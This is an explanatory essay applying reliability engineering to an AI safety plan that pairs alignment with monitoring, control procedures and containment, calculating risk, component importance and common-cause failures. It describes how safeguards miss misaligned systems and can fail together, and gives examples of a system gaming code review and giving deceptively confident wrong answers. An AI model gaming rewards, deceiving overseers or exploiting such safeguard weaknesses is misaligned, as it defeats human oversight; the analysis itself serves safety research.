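# Combining AI alignment with independent safeguards: how the structure of a safety plan changes research priorities

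## What is a plan that combines alignment with independent safeguards?

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that pursue what their developers intend. Safeguards are measures that don't depend on a system's motives and can prevent harm when alignment has failed. A plan that combines the two avoids catastrophe if every component of alignment holds or if at least one safeguard works. Catastrophe here means harm large enough to damage humanity, caused by a system that acts against its developers' intent.

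Three kinds of safeguard are common. Monitoring uses people or other software to watch what a system does and stop harmful actions in time. Control procedures limit what a system may do without review, for example by requiring a person's approval before an irreversible step. Containment restricts the system's access to things such as outside networks or other computers.

Large developers already consider both alignment and safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defence at Google DeepMind. The first is training meant to produce an aligned model, and the second is monitoring and access control in case it does not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and containment together as things to strengthen. The value of improving any one part depends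 on how the parts combine, which such lists do not specify.

### Chains and backups

A chain holds only if every link holds. If each of three links has a 90% chance of holding, the chain holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A hospital with three power supplies, however, can run its operating theatre on any one of them. If each supply has a 90% chance of working, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the theatre has power with probability 99.9%. The parts are equally reliable, so the difference comes from how they are arranged.

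An arrangement like the chain is conjunctive, meaning it succeeds only if every part succeeds. An arrangement like the power supplies is disjunctive, meaning it succeeds if at least one part does. Reliability engineers call the first a series structure and the second a parallel structure. Rausand, in the lecture slides *Structure Analysis*, gives each part a variable x that equals 1 if the part functions and 0 if it has failed. The state of a series structure is then the product x₁·x₂·…·xₙ, which is 0 if any part has failed. The state of a parallel structure is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), which is 0 only if every part has failed.

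A reliability block diagram shows these formulas as a picture. Each part is a block on a line running from left to right, and the system works if at least one path from end to end passes only through working blocks.

### The diagram of a combined plan

In the diagram of the combined plan, four parallel routes connect the two ends. The top route passes through three blocks in a row: correct specification, training that instils it, and persistence in new situations. The other three routes have one block each: monitoring, control procedures and containment. The plan avoids catastrophe if at least one route is open.

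The blocks on the top route are the alignment components. The specification is correct if the developers ask for and reward what they actually want. Training instils the specification if the finished system has the specified goal and no other. The goal persists if it still governs the system's behaviour in circumstances that training did not cover.

An example from Shah and colleagues shows how one of these conditions can hold without another. Developers reward a programming system according to how many of its code changes go into use after human review. The specification is already flawed, because a change with a subtle fault earns the same reward as a sound one if the reviewers miss the fault. The system may then learn to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, as the developers wanted. Under close review, the two goals lead to much the same behavior. The behavior differs once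 the developers, satisfied with the system's record, give it more permissions and less oversight.

The diagram has three blocks, but Shah and colleagues count two sources of misalignment. The first is a flawed specification, which they call "specification gaming". The second is "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad results in new situations. Goal misgeneralization belongs to two of the blocks, because the system learns the wrong goal in training but reveals it only in new situations. The division into three is therefore a modelling choice, and another author could defend two components or five.

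There is some reason to treat persistence as a separate component, because a system can pass every test of the first two components and still fail on persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and that the company paused access. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that a guarantee of alignment has to cover rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones.

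The diagram also shows which combinations of failures would make the whole plan fail. Rausand defines a minimal cut set as a group of parts that brings the system down if all of them fail, but not if only some of them do. The combined plan has three minimal cut sets, each made up of one alignment component and all three safeguards. Catastrophe therefore requires at least four failures, although a single failure is enough to make the alignment part of the plan fail.

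### The formula

The three alignment components hold with probabilities a₁, a₂ and a₃. The three safeguards have miss rates m₁, m₂ and m₃, where a miss rate is the probability that a safeguard fails to prevent harm, given that alignment has failed.

For independent parts in series, probabilities of success multiply, as Rausand, in *System of Independent Components*, derives. Alignment as a whole therefore holds with probability

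a = a₁ · a₂ · a₃

For independent backups it is the probabilities of failure that multiply. The joint miss rate, which is the probability that all the safeguards miss the same failure, is

M = m₁ · m₂ · m₃

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same product for layers of security that each miss an attack with some probability, and complains that everyone recommends layers while nobody says what a layer is worth. Catastrophe requires that alignment fail and that every safeguard then miss, so

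probability of catastrophe = (1 − a) · M

### A running example

The following figures are illustrative. They are not estimates of any real system, and their only purpose is to make the arithmetic visible.

| Part | Role | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | alignment component | holds: 0.8 |
| Training that instils it | alignment component | holds: 0.7 |
| Persistence in new situations | alignment component | holds: 0.6 |
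| Monitoring | safeguard | misses: 0.4 |
| Control procedures | safeguard | misses: 0.5 |
| Containment | safeguard | misses: 0.7 |

Alignment holds with probability a = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. A plan with alignment alone would therefore carry a risk of 1 − 0.336, or 66.4%, even though each component is more likely than not to hold.

The joint miss rate is M = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14. None of these safeguards is strong on its own (containment misses 70% of failures), but together they miss only 14%. The risk of the combined plan is 0.664 × 0.14 ≈ 9.3%, about a seventh of the risk without the safeguards.

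The 66.4% is the total probability of seven different states of the world. Specification alone fails with probability 8.4%, training alone with 14.4% and persistence alone with 22.4%. Two or more components fail together in the remaining 21.2%. The formula treats all seven states as equally misaligned and uses the same safeguard miss rates for each, whether one component fails or all three do. Real safeguards might work better against some of these failures than against others.

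### What the formula assumes

The formula treats each part as either working or failing, though real alignment surely comes in degrees. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough in practice, and answers that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times. The formula can accommodate approximate alignment if "holds" means "holds well enough that no catastrophe follows", but estimating *a* then requires judging how much alignment is enough.

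A related, pessimistic assumption is that every alignment failure would end in catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Someone who believes that only one misaligned system in ten would cause catastrophic harm can multiply both risks by 0.1, which lowers them to 0.93% for the combined plan and 6.6% for alignment alone. The ratio between the two stays the same, so the assumption affects the size of the risk much more than comparisons between parts of the plan.

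The formula also leaves out catastrophes that an aligned system might take part in, because it covers only misalignment. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from misuse by a person, honest mistakes by the system, and structural risks that arise among many people, organisations and systems.

Rausand explains independence as the condition that the failure of one part has no influence on the others, and he warns that the assumption is "not always realistic". By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of catastrophe equals the probability that alignment fails times the probability that all safeguards miss given that it has failed. This holds without independence. The assumption is needed within the two factors, where it justifies multiplying the three a's together and the three m's together.

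The miss rates are conditional on failed alignment, so they can already reflect some dependence between alignment and the safeguards. Suppose that the systems most likely to end training with the wrong goal are also the most capable, and that capable systems are harder to monitor. Monitoring then has a higher miss rate among misaligned systems than among systems in general, and the formula should use that higher rate. However, conditioning on failed alignment does not account for a single cause that makes several safeguards miss the same failure. In that case, the product understates the risk.

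### Why a measured catch rate may be the wrong input

If a developer estimates m₁ from how often monitoring catches errors, the estimate will mostly reflect ordinary mistakes, because most recorded errors will be of that kind. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as harm that the system did not know its outputs would lead to, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system does know, in a broad sense of the word. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that withstand its overseers' scrutiny, although it has the information that the answers are wrong. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to deal well with mistakes because no adversary is involved. A good score against mistakes is therefore weak evidence about misalignment.

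The error can be large. Suppose monitoring catches 95% of ordinary errors but, as in the running example, only 60% of harmful actions by a misaligned system. A developer who uses a miss rate of 0.05 instead of 0.4 gets a joint miss rate of 0.0175 and a risk of 1.2%. The true risk is 9.3%, eight times as high.

More data of the same kind would not help. If 99 of every 100 recorded incidents are ordinary errors, the overall catch rate in this example is 94.65%, which barely reflects the poor performance on the remaining 1%.

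Shah and colleagues describe a better source of evidence, which they call control evaluations. Testers adjust a model so that it tries to cause a harmless stand-in for real harm, then observe how far it gets. This at least measures the right kind of event. The result still depends on how closely the staged failure resembles a real one, and the failures that OpenAI found only in internal use are a reason to doubt that testers will anticipate every failure.

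### Needed components and alternative techniques

Some of the literature treats alignment as a set of backups rather than as the chain described so far. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers a stack of alignment techniques that are "redundant in the sense that each one is meant to be sufficient to ensure ...". A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01, while ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, provided that their failures are independent and that safety is lost only if all ten fail.

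If the three alignment figures in the running example belonged to alternative techniques of this kind, alignment would fail only when all three did, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024. The risk with alignment alone would fall from 66.4% to 2.4%, a factor of almost 28, and the risk with the safeguards would be about 0.3%. The three failure probabilities are unchanged, so the reduction comes entirely from arranging the techniques as backups instead of a chain.

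The techniques are alternatives if the system still pursues what its developers intend when one technique fails and the others succeed. Otherwise, each is a needed component. Correct specification is clearly a needed component, since flawless training towards the wrong goal produces a system with the wrong goal.

Many of the techniques that Dung and Mai discuss look like alternatives to one another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training reinforces the winner. Both methods indicate which outputs are good, and one could plausibly make up for the other's weakness. But combining such methods probably doesn't cover every weakness. Dung and Mai judge that all but one of the seven techniques they examine are vulnerable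 to systems that generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways, which is roughly a failure of persistence.

Alignment therefore most likely consists of a chain of needed components, some of which contain several techniques that back each other up. Suppose the training component holds with probability 0.7, and we add an independent second technique that does the same job with probability 0.5. The component then fails only if both techniques fail, so it holds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. This raises the probability that alignment as a whole holds from 0.336 to 0.408 and lowers the risk of the combined plan from 9.3% to 8.3%. Adding more training techniques could never lower the risk below 7.3%, the level at which the training component is certain to hold, because specification and persistence would be as doubtful as before. Applying the ten-technique calculation to alignment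 as a whole would wrongly suggest a much larger reduction.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three protective layers around an agent that runs on a language model. Their example is a service robot told to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's wishes and the applicable rules. The second checks whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third keeps speed and force within limits while the robot moves.

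These layers are in series, although they look like safeguards because they all sit outside the language model. Each deals with a different hazard, so perfect limits on force will not keep the robot out of the closed room. Bensalem and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of safety as a product of three success rates, each conditional on the layers before it, and conclude that strengthening one layer cannot compensate for a gap in another.

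General accounts of layered defence often fail to distinguish layers that address different failures from layers that back each other up. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes layers as complements rather than substitutes because each addresses a different failure. The same passage also describes each layer as covering some of the gaps in the others. Both statements can be true of one system, but they have opposite effects on the calculation of overall risk, so a developer has to specify which failures have a backup.

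| How the parts combine | Alignment holds | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three alignment components necessary, any one safeguard enough | 0.336 | 0.14 | 9.3% |
| Any one alignment technique enough, any one safeguard enough | 0.976 | 0.14 | 0.3% |
| All three alignment components necessary, two safeguards out of three necessary | 0.336 | 0.55 | 36.5% |
| All three alignment components necessary, all three safeguards necessary | 0.336 | 0.91 | 60.4% |

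The table applies the figures of the running example to four different structures. The top row is the combined plan, and a plan fits that row only if each of its safeguards can prevent the harm by itself. Monitoring can't do this if nobody responds to its alarms. In the running example, monitoring therefore includes the response, and its miss rate of 0.4 covers both failures to notice a harmful action and failures to stop it in time. These two steps form a small chain inside one of the backups, because both must succeed. For example, if monitoring noticed 75% of harmful actions and the people on duty stopped 80% of those in time, the two steps together would prevent 60% of harmful actions.

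## Which part of the plan is most worth improving if failures are independent?

If reliability is equally hard to improve by one percentage point in every part of the plan, monitoring is the part of the running example most worth improving. Lowering its miss rate from 40% to 39% cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.23 percentage points. Among the alignment components, persistence is the most worth improving, but one more point there cuts the risk by only 0.08 points. The order reverses once alignment is very likely to hold. The order also depends on measuring improvements in percentage points, which is not always the best unit.

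### The probability that a part is decisive

Reliability engineers measure the marginal value of a part by its Birnbaum importance, which is the change in a system's reliability per unit change in one part's reliability, with the others held fixed. Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed the measure in 1969. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, shows that three calculations give the same answer when the parts are independent:

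- the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the part's reliability
- the system's reliability if the part certainly works, minus its reliability if the part has certainly failed
- the probability that the part is decisive, meaning that the other parts are in a state where the system works if this part works and fails if it fails

The last of these is the easiest to apply to the combined plan. Persistence is decisive if the specification is correct, training has instilled it, and all three safeguards would miss a failure. If another component has already failed, persistence can't save alignment, and if any safeguard would work, there is no catastrophe left to prevent. The probability that persistence is decisive is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.14, or 0.078. For any alignment component i,

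importance of component i = (a / aᵢ) · M

where a / aᵢ is the probability that the other two components hold.

Monitoring is decisive if alignment has failed and both control procedures and containment miss the failure. This has probability 0.664 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.232. For any safeguard j,

importance of safeguard j = (1 − a) · M / mⱼ

where M / mⱼ is the probability that the other two safeguards miss.

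Neither result depends on the part's own reliability, because dividing by aᵢ or mⱼ removes it from the product. The risk therefore falls linearly as one part improves and the others stay the same, and the measure is exact for improvements of any size. Lowering the miss rate of monitoring from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts the risk by 0.1 × 0.232, from 9.3% to 7.0%. Raising persistence from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts it by 0.1 × 0.078, from 9.3% to 8.5%.

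| Part | Birnbaum importance in the running example | Birnbaum importance with components at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | 0.059 | 0.133 |
| Training that instils it | 0.067 | 0.134 |
| Persistence in new situations | 0.078 | 0.136 |
| Monitoring | 0.232 | 0.021 |
| Control procedures | 0.186 | 0.016 |
| Containment | 0.133 | 0.012 |

The safeguards' lead in the middle column comes partly from the structure of the plan, not only from the particular figures. If every part had a 50% chance of working, each component would be decisive with probability 1/32 and each safeguard with probability 7/32. A component is decisive only if the other two components work and all three safeguards fail. A safeguard is decisive whenever the other two safeguards fail and alignment fails, which happens in seven of the eight combinations of working and failed components.

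Rausand also recommends using the measure to decide where to collect better data. An analyst can start with rough estimates for every part, calculate the importances, and then spend most of the effort refining the estimates for the parts that score highest. In the running example, an error of 0.1 in the miss rate of monitoring shifts the estimated risk by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for the same error in the figure for specification.

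### Why the weakest component but the strongest safeguard

Persistence has the highest importance of the three alignment components and is the least reliable of them, while monitoring has the highest importance of the three safeguards and is the most reliable. Both results arise because a part's importance depends on the state of the other parts.

Improving one component helps only if the others hold. An improvement to persistence is the most likely to help, because specification and training both hold with probability 0.56. Better specification would help less often, because training and persistence both hold with probability only 0.42.

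Improving a safeguard is wasted on failures that another safeguard would stop. Control procedures and containment together miss 35% of alignment failures, which leaves many for monitoring to stop. Monitoring and control procedures together miss only 20%, so they would already stop most of the extra failures that better containment would catch.

Rausand derives the same pattern for a system of two parts with reliabilities p₁ and p₂. The importance of part 1 is p₂ if the parts are in series and 1 − p₂ if they are in parallel. He concludes that one should improve the weakest part of a series structure and the strongest part of a parallel one. The counterintuitive advice about parallel structures holds only if adding a point of reliability takes about the same effort in each part.

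### When alignment overtakes the safeguards

Setting the two formulas side by side and cancelling M shows that an alignment component has a higher importance than a safeguard when

(a / aᵢ) · mⱼ > 1 − a

The left side is the probability that the other two components hold and that this safeguard would miss. The right side is the probability that alignment fails. The miss rates of the other safeguards cancel, so adding a fourth safeguard would lower every existing score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

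No pair of parts in the running example meets this condition. The most favourable case for alignment compares persistence with containment, where the left side is 0.56 × 0.7, or 0.392, and the right side is 0.664. Alignment fails so often that an extra point for the safeguard would be worth more than an extra point for persistence even if the safeguard missed everything, which would raise the left side only to 0.56.

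If the three components instead hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the safeguards are unchanged, alignment holds with probability 0.941 and the combined plan's risk is about 0.8%. Persistence, the weakest component, now scores 0.136 and monitoring 0.021, so improving persistence by one percentage point is worth more than six times as much as improving monitoring by the same amount. Better safeguards help only when alignment fails, which now happens about 6% of the time. Improving any one component has become more valuable because the other two are much more likely to hold.

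The priority switches between these two cases. If all three components are equally reliable, improving one of them helps more than improving containment once each holds with probability above 0.81, at which point alignment as a whole holds with probability 0.54. The threshold is 0.86 for control procedures and 0.88 for monitoring, where alignment as a whole holds with probability 0.63 and 0.69. The threshold is higher for a better safeguard because a component affects the outcome only if that safeguard would miss the failure. For a safeguard that missed 5% of failures, each component would need to hold with probability 0.98, and alignment as a whole with probability 0.95.

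People who accept the same diagram and the same safeguard figures still have reason to disagree about priorities if they disagree about alignment. Someone who thinks alignment holds with probability 0.3 should prefer a one-point improvement to any of the safeguards, while someone who puts it at 0.9 should prefer a one-point improvement to any component.

### Complements and substitutes

Improving one part also changes how much improving another part is worth. Joint reliability importance measures this effect. Dewan and Jain's *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems* calculates it by differentiating the system's reliability with respect to the reliability of both parts. Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi's *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (2017) defines it as the system's reliability when both parts work, plus its reliability when both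 have failed, minus its reliability in each of the two cases where only one part works.

The parts are complements if the result is positive, because each then matters more when the other works, and substitutes if it is negative, because each then matters less. Eryilmaz and colleagues describe these cases as synergy and diminishing returns, respectively.

The reliability of a safeguard is 1 − mⱼ, the probability that it works. Differentiating the reliability of the combined plan, 1 − (1 − a) · M, gives

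two components i and k: + (a / aᵢaₖ) · M

two safeguards j and l: − (1 − a) · M / (mⱼmₗ)

a component i and a safeguard j: − (a / aᵢ) · M / mⱼ

Alignment components are therefore complements. Safeguards are substitutes for one another, and each safeguard is also a substitute for each alignment component.

The last result is easier to see by applying the four-case definition to persistence and monitoring. If monitoring works, the plan avoids catastrophe with certainty whether or not persistence holds, because monitoring alone is enough. If monitoring fails, the plan succeeds with probability 0.846 if persistence holds and 0.65 if it doesn't. The joint importance is 1 + 0.65 − 1 − 0.846 = −0.196. Equivalently, monitoring has an importance of 0.35 if persistence has failed but only 0.154 if it holds.

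Training and persistence show the opposite pattern. Persistence has an importance of 0.112 if training has succeeded and of zero if it has failed.

| Parts improved by 10 points each | Sum of the two separate falls in risk | Fall in risk when both improve |
|---|---|---|
| Training and persistence | 1.46 points | 1.57 points |
| Monitoring and control procedures | 4.18 points | 3.72 points |
| Persistence and monitoring | 3.11 points | 2.91 points |

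For improvements of this size, the interaction is small. Improving two safeguards still gains more than twice as much as improving two components, even though the interaction reduces the first gain and increases the second. "Complements" and "substitutes" describe only how one improvement changes the gain from another.

The signs depend on the layout, so they shouldn't be carried over from a different system. Dewan and Jain study parallel blocks arranged in series, and find that two parts are substitutes only if they are in the same parallel block. In their system, a single series part and a part of a parallel block are complements, because the system needs both the series part and the block. Jain, Dewan and Rani (2014), in *Multicomponent joint reliability importance of series-in-parallel and parallel-in-series systems*, also treat the reverse layout, with series blocks arranged in parallel.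 The combined plan has this second layout, since alignment is one route through the diagram and each safeguard is another.

A small change to the plan's purpose would make alignment and safeguards complements instead of substitutes. If developers also worried about thieves who could copy a model and retrain it for harm, and either of two locks would keep them out, safety would require alignment and at least one working lock. The locks would still be substitutes for each other, but better alignment would make them more valuable, because there would be more to lose if both failed.

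Suppose a developer always improves the part with the highest Birnbaum importance, and every point of improvement takes the same effort. This rule evens out the components of the alignment chain, which are complements, but widens the gaps among the safeguards, which are substitutes. In the chain, once persistence has risen from 0.6 to 0.7, it ties with training, and the developer would then improve the two together. Among the safeguards, if the miss rate of monitoring falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the importance of monitoring stays at 0.232, while the importance of control procedures drops from 0.186 to 0.093 and that of persistence from 0.078 to 0.039. The developer would therefore keep working on monitoring until it was perfect. This would be a poor plan in practice, because the last points of a miss rate are unlikely to take the same effort as the first.

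### Points or proportions

Reducing the failure rate by one percentage point is a much bigger achievement in some parts of the plan than in others. For example, cutting a 40% miss rate in monitoring to 39% removes a fortieth of the misses, while cutting another component's failure rate from 3% to 2% removes a third of its failures.

We can instead compare improvements that halve each part's probability of failure. Halving any safeguard's miss rate halves M and therefore the risk of catastrophe. For monitoring, this means lowering the miss rate by 20 points, each of which cuts the risk by 0.232 points, and for containment it means lowering it by 35 points, at 0.133 points each. Both cut the risk by about 4.6 points, so the strongest safeguard no longer appears most worth improving.

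Halving a component's failure probability reduces the risk by less than half, unless that component is the only possible cause of misalignment. For example, raising persistence from 0.6 to 0.8 halves its failure probability but lowers the risk by only 17%. This removes half of the cases in which only persistence fails, but none of the cases in which specification or training fails.

This also undermines the reversal in the case with strong alignment. There, raising persistence from 0.97 to 0.985 halves its failure probability and removes about 25% of the risk. Halving any of the miss rates still removes 50%, even though a percentage point of persistence is worth more than a percentage point of monitoring. The switching condition therefore compares improvements in percentage points, and anyone who uses it needs some idea of how much work a percentage point would take.

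| Part | Fall in risk if its failure probability halves | Fall in risk if it becomes perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | 0.6 points (6%) | 1.2 points (13%) |
| Training that instils it | 1.0 points (11%) | 2.0 points (22%) |
| Persistence in new situations | 1.6 points (17%) | 3.1 points (34%) |
| Any one safeguard | 4.6 points (50%) | 9.3 points (100%) |

The right-hand column shows what Rausand calls the improvement potential, the gain from replacing a part with a perfect one. It equals the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the part's current probability of failure. All the safeguards have the same improvement potential, because a single perfect safeguard would prevent every catastrophe the model covers.

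A perfect part is usually unattainable, so Rausand also defines a credible improvement potential, which uses the best attainable part instead. This can change which part is most worth improving. Suppose the best attainable monitoring would still miss 30% of failures, while the best attainable methods could raise persistence to 0.9. The better monitoring would cut the risk by 2.3 points, and the better persistence would cut it by 2.4. Persistence offers the larger reduction, despite having a third of monitoring's Birnbaum importance, because it has more room to improve.

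The percentages in brackets are each part's improvement potential divided by the total risk. Rausand calls this criticality importance, the probability that a part caused the failure, given that the system has failed. In 34% of catastrophes, persistence would be the only broken alignment component, so repairing it would have prevented the catastrophe. The same is true of training in 22% and specification in 13%. In the remaining 32%, two or more alignment components would have failed, so repairing just one would not have been enough. Repairing any one of the safeguards would have prevented the catastrophe in every case.

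Perfecting persistence removes the same share of the risk with or without safeguards. With alignment alone, it lowers the risk by 22.4 points, from 66.4% to 44.0%. In the combined plan, it lowers the risk by 3.1 points, from 9.3% to 6.2%. Both reductions are 34% of the starting risk, because M multiplies the risk before and after the improvement and cancels from the ratio.

Whether to use the points or the percentage depends on the alternatives. The choice makes no difference when comparing two improvements to the same plan, because both percentages are of the same total. A funder comparing alignment research with work on an unrelated danger needs to use the points. For that funder, good safeguards do reduce the value of alignment research, here to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be.

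The ranking changes again if a part is lost entirely. *Importance measures with finite changes* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2012) distinguishes measures of small changes, such as Birnbaum importance, from measures of drastic ones, such as risk achievement worth, the factor by which the risk rises if a part is certain to fail. This factor is 2.5 for monitoring, which would raise the risk to 23.2%, and 2 for control procedures. It is 1.5 for each of the three alignment components, since the failure of any one breaks the chain, and 1.4 for containment. A developer who has to cut something from this plan should therefore give up containment before any alignment component, and monitoring last.

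### What an improvement costs

Xie and Shen (1989), in *On ranking of system components with respect to different improvement actions*, argue that the ranking of parts should depend on which improvement is available, and that Birnbaum importance can't be used directly for this purpose. In the combined plan, monitoring is the best choice if the improvement is one more point of reliability. If the improvement is an independent duplicate that works half the time, all three safeguards are equally good choices, because adding the duplicate to any of them halves the joint miss rate.

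When a point of improvement costs more for some parts than for others, the next small sum is best spent on the part with the highest importance per unit of cost. Monitoring has 1.75 times the importance of containment, so it is the better choice as long as a point on monitoring costs less than 1.75 times as much as a point on containment. Monitoring is also a better choice than persistence, even if it costs almost three times as much per point.

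Cutting a percentage point from a small miss rate may take more effort than cutting one from a large miss rate, because the failures that a good safeguard still misses are probably the difficult ones. If each halving of a miss rate takes the same effort, the effort per point is inversely proportional to the miss rate, and a point on monitoring takes 1.75 times as much effort as a point on containment. All three safeguards are then equally worth improving. If the effort rises faster than that as the miss rate falls, the weakest safeguard becomes the best one to improve, contrary to the advice for parallel structures.

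Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), reach a similar view of a different problem. They describe three layers of defence against human extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and recover. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so its probability of doing so is

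p = c · g · e

where c is the probability of getting past prevention, g the probability of then getting past response, and e the probability of then getting past resilience.

Reducing c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 · g · e, so the benefit depends on how weak the other layers are, but halving any one of c, g or e halves p whatever the other two are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relative changes and asking which of the three probabilities we can halve the most times.

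They expect a probability close to 100% to be especially hard to halve. For example, people could try to detect and deflect a large asteroid, which is prevention, or secure food production in advance, which is resilience. But an asteroid large enough to cause a catastrophe would very likely cause a global one, and a response may do little to prevent that. They would therefore spend the money on prevention and resilience. In the running example, the same reasoning counts against improving containment, which misses 70% of failures. This conflicts with the expectation that small miss rates are the hardest to halve. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that can't be answered from the formula.

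For dangers that every layer has a decent chance of stopping, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend dividing a large budget among all three layers, because spending on any one layer has diminishing returns. Suppose that, for each safeguard in the running example, the first halving of the miss rate costs $1 million and the second costs $2 million. A developer with $3 million could halve all three miss rates and bring the risk down from 9.3% to 1.2%, or halve one of them twice and bring it down to 2.3%. If every halving cost $1 million, both approaches would give 1.2%, so the multiplication of miss rates is not itself a reason to divide the budget. A developer with only $1 million could afford just one halving, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defence in depth tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

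Their analysis leaves out interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. The halving rule works only if strengthening one layer doesn't change the others, which independence guarantees in the combined plan.

Alignment counts as a single layer that fails with probability 0.664. Halving that probability is difficult because all three of alignment's components must succeed. Perfecting persistence alone would lower it only to 0.44. To reach 0.332, developers would have to perfect persistence and also raise training's success probability from 0.7 to 0.835, or raise all three components to about 0.87. Lowering monitoring's miss rate from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce the risk of catastrophe by as much as halving alignment's failure probability.

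## What changes if one cause can defeat alignment and the safeguards together?

If the circumstances that break alignment also weaken every safeguard, the combined plan is riskier than you would estimate from the reliability of each part alone. In the example worked out below, the risk rises from 9.3% to 16.3%, even though each part is as reliable on average as before. Most of that risk comes from one unfavourable state of the world, so improvements that don't work in that state lose much of their value.

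### Common causes

A common cause is one condition that makes several parts fail together. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* (Rausand and Lundteigen) describes two pressure sensors that back each other up. Either sensor may break down by itself, but neither detects high pressure if solids plug their shared connection or a technician miscalibrates both. Zio (2025) uses the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant as an example and warns that analysts who leave out dependent failures can grossly underestimate risk.

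Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a wrong calibration. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several parts to that fault, such as the same technician following the same procedure on two sensors. Engineers can prevent root causes, which also prevents some failures of single parts, or they can remove coupling factors by separating the parts and building them differently.

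A cascade, in which the failure of one part causes another to fail, is different from a common cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* does not count cascades as common causes because analysts normally model them explicitly. The combined plan would have a cascade if reviewers approved actions based on monitoring reports, because a monitoring failure would then also disable the control procedures. An analyst can add that link to the diagram, which may omit a common cause entirely.

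One plausible common cause in the combined plan is a system that is much more capable than its developers believe. Its goal may not persist in situations that nobody thought to test, and the developers will have designed all three safeguards for a weaker system. The coupling factor is the mistaken estimate of the system's capability, which the developers used for every part of the plan.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), reports that most of the recent safety assessments of nuclear plants had found that common causes contributed significantly to the frequency of core damage. The IAEA generally treats fully diverse components as not susceptible to common cause failures, but it warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. Monitoring and control procedures would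 contain an identical part if both relied on the same AI model to judge whether an action is harmful, even though they look diverse.

A theorem in Miziuła and Navarro's *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* implies that if parts tend to fail together, a parallel structure becomes less reliable but a series structure becomes more reliable. Alignment is a series structure because it needs specification, training and persistence all to succeed. If specification and training failed only when persistence failed too, alignment would hold with probability 0.6 instead of 0.336. Common causes are therefore dangerous to the combined plan mainly where one part serves as a backup for another.

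### The beta factor

The most common way to put a number on common causes is the beta factor, β, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the fraction of a part's failures that come from common causes. The model assumes that this fraction is constant and that a common cause always makes every part in the group fail. For n safeguards that each have miss rate m, the joint miss rate is approximately

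βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that the common cause occurs, and the second is the probability that all the safeguards miss for separate reasons. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of failures and β is 0.1. Two safeguards then both miss 1.8% of failures, compared with 1% if they were independent. Three all miss about 1.1%, compared with 0.1%. The joint miss rate can't fall below 1%, however many safeguards the developer adds.

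For Dung and Mai's ten alignment techniques, a beta factor of 0.1 raises the joint failure probability from one in ten billion to 1%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since experience in nuclear plants shows that common causes don't always disable every backup. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers the beta-factor model reasonably accurate in some cases for up to three or four redundant parts, and too conservative beyond that.

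*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes how much more reliable individual parts may need to be when a common cause can make several fail together. In its example, a system needs two of its three parts to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the parts failed independently, each could fail 1.8% of the time. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each can fail only about 0.5% of the time.

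Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as the parts improve, which greatly affects how much an improvement is worth. Suppose a developer halves the miss rate of each of three safeguards from 10% to 5%. If β stays at 0.1, the joint miss rate falls from about 1.1% to 0.5%. But if the work removes only failures unique to one safeguard, the common cause still occurs 1% of the time, β doubles to 0.2, and the joint miss rate hardly changes. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which of these happens in practice.

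### Why separately built parts still fail together

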